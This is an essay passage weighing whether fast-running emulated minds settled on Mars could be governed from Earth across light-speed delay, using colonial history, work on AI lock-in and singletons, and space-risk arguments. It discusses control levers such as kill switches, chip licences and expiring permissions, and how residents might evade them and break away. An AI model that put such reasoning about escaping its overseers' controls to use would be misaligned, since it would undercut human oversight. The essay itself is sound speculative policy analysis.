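The telegraph was close to an experiment on delay, because it sped up information while ships still took weeks to carry people and goods. Its effects are easiest to measure in trade. The economist Claudia Steinwender studied the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool before and after the Atlantic cable opened in 1866. News that had taken about ten days by steamship now took about one. Merchants adjusted their exports to more recent prices, the gap between prices in the two cities narrowed, and average trade rose. This is unusually good evidence that delay itself affects decisions, but it may not apply to a disobedient governor, who might not want the news as the merchants did.

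South Africa had no telegraph cable to London in 1878. Sir Bartle Frere, Britain's high commissioner there, wanted to break the power of the Zulu kingdom, but the government in London wanted to avoid war. In November the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, complained to the prime minister that "I cannot really control him without a telegraph", and added that he wasn't sure he could with one. Frere sent the Zulu king an ultimatum in December, and the war began in January 1879. On 22 January the Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana, and London heard about it on 11 February, nearly three weeks later. Kilo-ems on Mars would experience a delay almost as long.

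A cable reached South Africa by the end of the year, but Hicks Beach's doubt was reasonable. In 1904 Francis Younghusband led a British expedition to Tibet, and a telegraph line followed it most of the way. The government in London had told him to demand no more money than Tibet could pay in three years. Younghusband signed a treaty that spread the payments over 75 years and let British troops occupy a valley until Tibet finished paying. The government cut the sum by two thirds within months. The telegraph had not made Younghusband obey, but it probably helped the government correct him before the terms took effect.

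In these cases, delay looks like one cause of disobedience among several. The sample is also skewed, because people remember the governors who started wars. Many others presumably followed their instructions, and historians wrote less about them.

### Did longer delays mean shorter rule?

The length of the delay does not predict how long an empire kept a colony. Spain held the Philippines from 1565 to 1898, although for much of that time letters went through Mexico and a reply from Madrid could take two years or more. It held Mexico for 33 fewer years, and it kept Cuba, which was far closer than Manila, until 1898 as well. Britain lost thirteen of its North American colonies in 1776, when a letter took only a month or two to cross the Atlantic.

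Other differences explain these dates better. The North American colonies had a large settler population with its own elected assemblies. Spanish settlers in the Philippines were few and depended on the empire for protection and trade. In most of mainland Spanish America, letters had been slow for almost three centuries before the movement towards independence began. It began after Napoleon captured the Spanish king in 1808, which left the colonies unsure whom to obey.

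Four cases are too few for a statistical test, but they rule out the claim that a delay of months makes ruling from a distance impossible. In place of quick orders, rulers used appointments, careers, trade, shared religion and occasionally a fleet.

### Rulers and subjects at different speeds

The colonial comparison fails mainly because ruler and colony lived at the same speed. If the king's council in Madrid spent six months on a question, colonists in Mexico waited six months plus the voyages. Kilo-ems waiting for the same council would experience those six months as 500 years, wherever they lived. The table of journeys above compares only message travel time, which was often the smaller part of a colonial delay too.

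One Earth year after founding a settlement, kilo-ems would have experienced a thousand years, about the time that separates people today from King Cnut. Spain's three centuries in Mexico would fit into 110 Earth days, which is less than the interval between the twice-yearly reports SpaceX must send to the FCC. A viceroy's six-year term would last a little over two Earth days.

The mismatch would weaken most of the methods that held empires together. Officials in Peru behaved well partly because they hoped for a better post or a comfortable retirement in Spain, and the people who would judge them aged at the same rate they did. If a kilo-em served for ten subjective years, less than four days would pass for its reviewers on Earth, and they would have almost no time to find out what it had done.

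Some features of digital minds might make their settlements less likely to grow apart from Earth. Colonies grew apart from their rulers partly because the settlers died and their children had never seen the home country. Emulations need not die, so the founders of a settlement could still remember Earth after a thousand subjective years. Nobody knows whether they would still feel any loyalty to it, because no one has lived that long.

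Anyone sent to enforce an order would also arrive long after the order itself. In the age of sail, a letter and a regiment could cross the ocean on the same ship, and Gasca came to Peru soon after the decision to send him. A spacecraft takes more than ten thousand times as long as a radio order to reach Mars. If no kill switch worked, kilo-ems who ignored the order would have subjective centuries before anyone could reach them.

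## Would distant minds become self-governing by default?

Light-speed delay would almost certainly leave fast minds on Mars to run their own daily affairs, but the delay alone would not let them make their own laws or free them from Earth's authority. How much self-government they gained would depend more on how quickly people on Earth answered their questions, whether the settlement could make its own hardware, and what its residents wanted.

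### Three degrees of self-rule

A settlement has operational autonomy if it makes its daily decisions locally, self-government if its residents make their own rules, and independence if they recognise no outside authority. A submarine captain has operational autonomy. The Faroe Islands govern most of their own affairs under Denmark, and Iceland, formerly under Danish rule, is independent.

Delay is enough to produce operational autonomy. Kilo-ems on Mars would wait between 4 and 31 subjective days for a reply from Earth, even if Earth answered immediately, so they would have to decide for themselves who works on what tomorrow and how to fix a program that has just crashed. Such autonomy is different from self-government, since the Perseverance rover steers itself for much the same reason and nobody thinks of it as self-governing.

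Decisions about rules can wait longer than repairs to a crashed program. Earth could write a legal code and station an overseer on Mars to apply it. Over subjective centuries, the overseer would meet cases nobody had foreseen, and its rulings would build up into a body of local law. But this local government would not be self-government if the residents had no say in choosing the overseer.

If Earth lost control of a distant settlement, the residents still might not get much say, because a local dictator could take over. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies. A ruler on Mars would keep the benefit of running faster, but a ruler on Earth would lose much of it because its orders would still take minutes to reach Mars.

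To become independent, the residents would have to refuse Earth's authority and survive Earth's response. Delay would give them time to prepare, but they would still need a motive and a supply of spare parts.

### Do cultures split when answers take too long?

Henson asks, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks into smaller ones. He thinks fibre-optic cables are pushing the world towards a single culture because they have cut the delay between any two places to less than a second. If minds sped up a million times, the subjective delay would return, and he expects that culture to split into many. He says the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, although he isn't sure how far the example applies to uploaded minds. Rome's messages had been slow throughout the centuries the empire lasted, so slowness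 alone can't explain why it fell when it did.

In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replies that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that many separate cultures persist today although anyone can talk to anyone. He also says that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far they can talk. He thinks ems might well have some unit of organisation about as wide as the distance over which they can chat, but he expects important dealings on larger scales too. Colonial history supports him, since Spain governed Mexico by letter for three centuries.

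Hanson is right that quick conversation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared culture, but the people in his examples all lived at the same speed. A kilo-em on Mars who subscribed to a daily newspaper from Earth would get a new issue every 2.7 subjective years. The films, novels and songs that humans made in one Earth year would have to last the settlement a thousand subjective years. However much the residents loved Earth's culture, they would have to make nearly all of their own, as would kilo-ems in London.

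If Earth also had a large city of kilo-ems, the two populations could exchange letters, jokes and arguments at the same pace, waiting at most a subjective month for each reply, which is close to Hanson's historical cases. Fast minds on Earth would therefore do more to keep Mars culturally close than a faster link would, although the two populations might grow closer to each other and further from the humans who were supposed to be in charge.

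Jacob Cannell makes a more quantitative version of Henson's argument. He divides the delay between two places by the time a neuron takes to fire, about a thousandth of a second for a human. When messages took months, the ratio was over a billion. New ideas and words arose locally much faster than they could spread, so cultures and languages drifted apart. On today's internet the ratio is in the hundreds, and Cannell thinks cultures are now converging. For minds running a million times faster on the same internet, the ratio would be about 100 million, which he compares to the Roman Empire and pre-Civil War America. At a billion times human speed, the ratio approaches 100 billion, and he thinks world government and even modern markets would be unlikely or impossible.

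His measure also works for distant minds.

| Where the minds are | Ratio at *s* = 1,000 | Ratio at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 million | 1.3 billion |
| Mars | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 190 billion to 1.3 trillion |
| Neptune | 14 to 16 billion | 14 to 16 trillion |

Kilo-ems anywhere on the eight planets would be below the 100 billion level, at which Cannell no longer expects common government to work. They would reach it about 28 light-hours from Earth, a little farther than Voyager 1 is now. Minds running a million times faster than humans would pass it even on Mars at its nearest. Cannell's two examples for the 100 million level were large states that worked for a long time. The second ended in civil war, but telegraph lines already connected North and South when the fighting began.

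The ratio is a better guide to drift in language and taste than to obedience, though it may overstate even that drift. Cannell points out that the Indo-European languages grew apart over five or six thousand years, which kilo-ems would live through in five or six Earth years. But that drift built up over some two hundred generations of children, who learned to speak from their parents with small errors. Hanson expects em children to be rare, and a settlement could replace retiring workers with archived copies of its founders. Each replacement would arrive with fresh memories of Earth and speak as the founders did when they left.

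### Can a capital govern across light-speed delay?

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* (2026) argues that "no single capital can govern across light-speed delay in any ordinary sense". The essay is about human settlers, for whom a message to Mars takes minutes. It says that a rule from Earth means little if it arrives after the emergency has passed, and that a habitat can't pause its life support during a legal dispute. It concludes that each settlement needs some authority of its own, built into its procedures and automatic systems.

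It describes a future in which Earth remains the cultural, financial and legal center for a long time, and it does not predict that Mars will declare independence. Mars might become semi-autonomous, and asteroid mines might have corporate or cooperative governments. Shared technical standards would hold these places together, much as trade and mutual protection held together the Hanseatic League, an alliance of medieval merchant cities in northern Europe.

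Emergencies are a good reason for operational autonomy but a weaker reason for self-government, because a tax code or a murder appeal can easily wait 45 minutes. The essay's claim that distance rather than ideology ends empires is too strong even for the age of sail. The case is better for kilo-ems, since every answer from Mars at its farthest would take a subjective month, but many human courts and tax offices take longer than that.

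The Space Review essay is more useful on who would hold power. It expects practical authority to belong to whoever runs the relays, docking schedules, registries and insurance that settlements depend on. It compares this to shipping, where a vessel can fly one country's flag, carry another's insurance and obey the rules of whichever port it needs next. In its most recent example, the G7 countries capped the price of Russian seaborne oil by controlling access to shipping, finance and insurance. It suggests that an embargo in space might be enforced with expired access keys instead of naval patrols.

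This kind of power would weaken Earth if the important systems were on Mars and strengthen it if they were on Earth. Whoever could reach the controls of a fuel depot in Mars orbit would control the depot. A bank in Frankfurt could freeze the settlement's account within the hour, and the kilo-ems would find out 2 to 15 subjective days later.

### Could Earth's rules last without messages from Earth?

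Henson, Cannell and The Space Review all assume that rulers need to keep sending messages. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. If they are right, Earth could send such an institution to Mars and would not need to send it further messages.

Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. An AI institution could store a detailed statement of its goals, perhaps along with emulations of the people who set them, so that later officials could ask what they had meant. It could keep several copies of these records, compare them regularly and correct any that differed. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of having a particular bit flipped between comparisons, a majority vote would restore the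 wrong value only about three times in a trillion. The institution could also replace its AI officials with copies of the stored originals whenever they began to change.

None of this would take longer or work worse on Mars than in London. A thousand subjective years would have little effect on an official that restarted from the same file every morning.

The argument assumes that someone can give an AI the goals they intend, which people can't yet do reliably. It also assumes that the institution has enough power on Mars to overrule the residents, and that they can't tamper with it. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the idea of lasting "lock-in" in a series of essays, later wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

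Exact copying would also preserve disloyalty. If the residents broke away, they could store their own constitution and restore their officials from it, so after ten thousand subjective years the settlement would be as determined to stay independent as on the day it left Earth's control. Copying also preserves a goal better than it preserves agreement about what the goal requires. Two identical officials, one on Earth and one on Mars, could reach opposite decisions because they had seen different evidence.

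The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which has the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even have no headquarters, if everyone came to share the same values, or if people followed a moral code that required them to favour its other followers, which would make joining worthwhile. A singleton could contain many independent groups with different aims, and leave them alone apart from enforcing a few background conditions.

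A singleton based on a shared moral code could cover the whole solar system without fast messages, because each settlement would enforce the code on itself. But Bostrom's moral code spreads only if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, and on Mars neighbours would have to do both. If most of them stopped caring about the code, the news might reach Earth within 22 minutes and still be weeks out of date in the subjective time of fast-running minds.

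Bostrom also says that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within its reach. So although the concept shows that common rule could take a form that delay doesn't damage, it can't show that Mars would stay under common rule.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Over much of that history, messages got faster relative to thought. Fast minds would reverse that trend, and Cannell complains that Bostrom doesn't consider how thinking speed affects the subjective speed of light. This objection applies to a singleton that depends on a central office, but much less to one that depends on shared values or local enforcers.

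A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* proposed governing distant settlements through "acausal trade", in which two parties who can't communicate each work out what the other wants and act as if they had made a deal. The commenter suggests that an empire with good enough simulations might not need messages to prevent rebellion. But to predict a settlement of kilo-ems, Earth would need a model that ran at least as fast as they did, and the most accurate model would be copies of the residents. Those copies would be a second population with the same grievances, close enough to reach Earth's networks.

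### What would Mars still need from Earth?

A settlement would need parts regardless of the signal delay. Hanson argues that physical transport would seem so slow to ems that they would make most things locally. Kilo-ems would want to do this, but a new settlement on Mars would have to import almost everything at first, especially chips. A chip factory on Earth typically takes years to build and has suppliers in dozens of countries. Thinking faster would help kilo-ems design one, but it wouldn't speed up physical steps such as setting concrete.

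Embargoes also work at the usual pace, which makes them feel very slow to fast minds. Suppose a tenth of the settlement's processors fail each Earth year and no new ones arrive. The figure is only an assumption, since nobody has run a data centre on Mars. Half the processors would be gone after 6.6 Earth years. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, everyone could keep going at half speed, then at a quarter, and so on. Starting from a speedup of 1,000, each resident would get about

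1,000 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 9,500 subjective years

before the hardware gave out, where 0.105 is the continuous rate of decline that removes a tenth each year. A threat to run out of chips in several thousand years would not frighten many humans, though minds that expected to live that long might take it more seriously.

The embargo would harm the residents sooner for two reasons. Slowing down doesn't reduce the memory that each mind needs, so once the spare memory had failed, some minds would have to stop running and survive only in storage, if the storage lasted. The settlement could also run out of another essential part first. If the only spare cooling pump broke, the residents could need a shipment from Earth long before they ran short of processors. They would then have to wait for the planets to line up, which happens about every 26 months, and for a flight of about seven months.

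Energy would give Earth less leverage. Earth could not cut off sunlight, and a reactor already on Mars would keep running until it needed fuel or repairs.

Earth's fastest sanctions would be digital. It could stop paying for the settlement's work, cut off its access to archives and markets, or let the chips' expiring permissions lapse. Each would take effect within minutes or days of clock time. Letting the permissions lapse would be by far the strongest sanction because it would stop the minds themselves, unless the residents had found a way around the permissions.

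### One Earth year on Mars

Suppose 1,000 kilo-ems start work on Mars under a legal code from Earth. In one Earth year, they experience 1,000 subjective years. No supply ship arrives during that year, because launch opportunities come only every 26 months. A local overseer can apply the code but not change it.

By the end of the first Earth day, the residents have run their own affairs for 2.7 subjective years and developed their own habits, regardless of the code's rules for daily work.

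The code will have gaps. If the residents meet one question per subjective year that it doesn't answer, they will send Earth a thousand questions per Earth year. At an hour each, answering them would take about half of a full-time official's year. With staff on duty around the clock, every answer would reach Mars within 73 subjective days. At one question per subjective month, perhaps a dozen officials could cope. So a small, quick office on Earth could in principle continue to make the settlement's rules, though it would have to keep up with a century of the settlement's history about every five weeks.

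If each answer had to build on the last, Earth could complete only about 5,000 exchanges a year with Mars at its farthest, or nearly 8,000 at its nearest, which is still several per subjective year. But if every question went to a parliament that took a month to answer it, Earth would answer fewer than twelve a year, and each answer would take more than 80 subjective years to arrive. In practice, the residents would make their own rules and present them to Earth as temporary.

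On the assumption above, a settlement that can't make its own chips ends the year with 900 of every 1,000 processors. Its residents could all still be running, at 900 times human speed, on chips that Earth registered and perhaps licensed. They may well be governing themselves, but if the licences work, a declaration of independence would last only until the current licences expired. If the licences don't work, the residents could live without Earth for thousands of subjective years while their equipment slowly wore out, and they might use that time to build a chip factory.

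Now suppose the settlement has a chip factory from the start. The result depends on how quickly the factory can double the settlement's hardware.

| Time to double the hardware | Kilo-ems after one Earth year | Share of hardware made on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1,150 | 13 per cent |
| Six months | 4,000 | 75 per cent |
| One month | 4.1 million | Almost all |

The last row is close to Hanson's estimate for an em economy on Earth, which doubles every few weeks. At that rate, Mars would have as many mind-hours as four billion humans, and Earth could check or switch off almost none of the hardware unless the factory built Earth's controls into every chip. A factory that doubled the hardware every five years would still replace failed processors, so the settlement could last indefinitely. But if Earth shut off the other chips, the Martian-made ones could run only a small part of the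 population.

With a fast factory, the residents could be independent by the end of the year, but neither the factory nor the delay is enough to predict whether they would want to be. Their customers, relatives and backup copies could all be on Earth, and some residents might trust a distant government more than the neighbours who would run an independent one. They might also agree with Earth about most things, especially if nearly all of them were recent copies of the same few founders.

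### Should distant minds govern themselves?

If the minds matter morally, the usual argument for self-government, that people should have a say in the rules they live under, applies to them. Their speed strengthens it. A government on Earth with a four-year term would rule kilo-ems for 4,000 subjective years before anyone could vote it out. A settler who agreed to ten calendar years of rule from Earth would live under it for ten thousand subjective years. Copies made from that settler would remember agreeing, but it's doubtful that the memory would bind them, since they were never asked themselves. Engineers might avoid complaints by building minds that were content to obey, but many people would think that worse.

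The Space Review warns that delay can itself disenfranchise people, and argues that the political task in space is more to preserve participation than to declare independence. Giving Mars a seat in a parliament on Earth would be a start, but its delegate would have to slow down to human speed to follow the debate, and voters on Mars would live through 2.7 years during a day's session.

Deciding how many votes the kilo-ems should have is also hard. One vote per mind rewards whoever makes the most copies. Under speed-weighted voting, which Hanson thinks is feasible, a kilo-em would have 1,000 votes. If it split its computing power among 1,000 copies running at human speed, they would also have 1,000 votes in total, so splitting would gain no votes. The settlement of 1,000 kilo-ems would have a million votes, against about eight billion for humanity. Matching the human vote would take about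 eight million kilo-ems.

The weakness of weighting votes by speed is that anyone rich enough could buy an election by running faster. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, its voting power is proportional to spending on hardware. The rule does at least fit the idea that someone who lives through more of a law's consequences should have more say in it.

The main argument against self-government is that it could endanger everyone else. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make catastrophe more likely. Technology that can steer asteroids away from Earth can also be used to steer them towards it, and worlds that had grown apart would have reasons to fear each other.

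Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a statistical argument about settlements around other stars. If some disasters could destroy a whole galaxy's civilisation, such as self-replicating weapons, then any one of the settlements could start one. With *n* settlements that each have a yearly chance *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is

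1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

If a thousand settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 63 per cent within a thousand years and keep rising towards 100 per cent. If the danger came from thinking, such as designing a weapon, a single settlement of kilo-ems could reach the same 63 per cent in a thousand years, because it would experience a million subjective years in that time.

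The result depends on *p* staying above some fixed level. If the total risk began at one in a thousand a year and halved every century as defences improved, it would add up to only about 13 per cent over all time. Stone thinks attack will eventually beat defence, but the reader who proposed acausal trade thinks most of the listed disasters can be defended against, unless physicists are badly wrong about the laws of nature. That reader also expects AI to advance so fast that rogue settlers would have little time to get beyond their parent civilisation's control. Stone accepts that each disaster is doubtful, but thinks at least one or two are probably real.

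In a similar dispute, Phil Torres argued in 2018 that spreading into space would make humanity less secure, because there would be no common government to keep distant settlements from attacking each other. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

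Stone's remedy is a government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers, that nobody can overthrow or avoid, and that can see and prevent anything dangerous. Stone admits that this has "very authoritarian vibes" and compares some of the requirements to a description of God. Bostrom gives a reason to be wary of it: when one country goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries can serve as examples, but none of this is possible if a single government covers everyone and goes bad. An independent Mars would be a danger to Earth, but it might also be the only place people could go if Earth's government went bad.

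Mars is also much closer than the places Stone worries about. Earth can watch it through telescopes, inspect its transmissions and eventually send ships, so Earth has less need for total control. It could let the settlement govern itself and keep authority over a short list of matters, such as torture, weapons and what software may come back to Earth. The residents would still need a way to change the list, because if Earth reviewed it once a year, a mistake could last a thousand subjective years.
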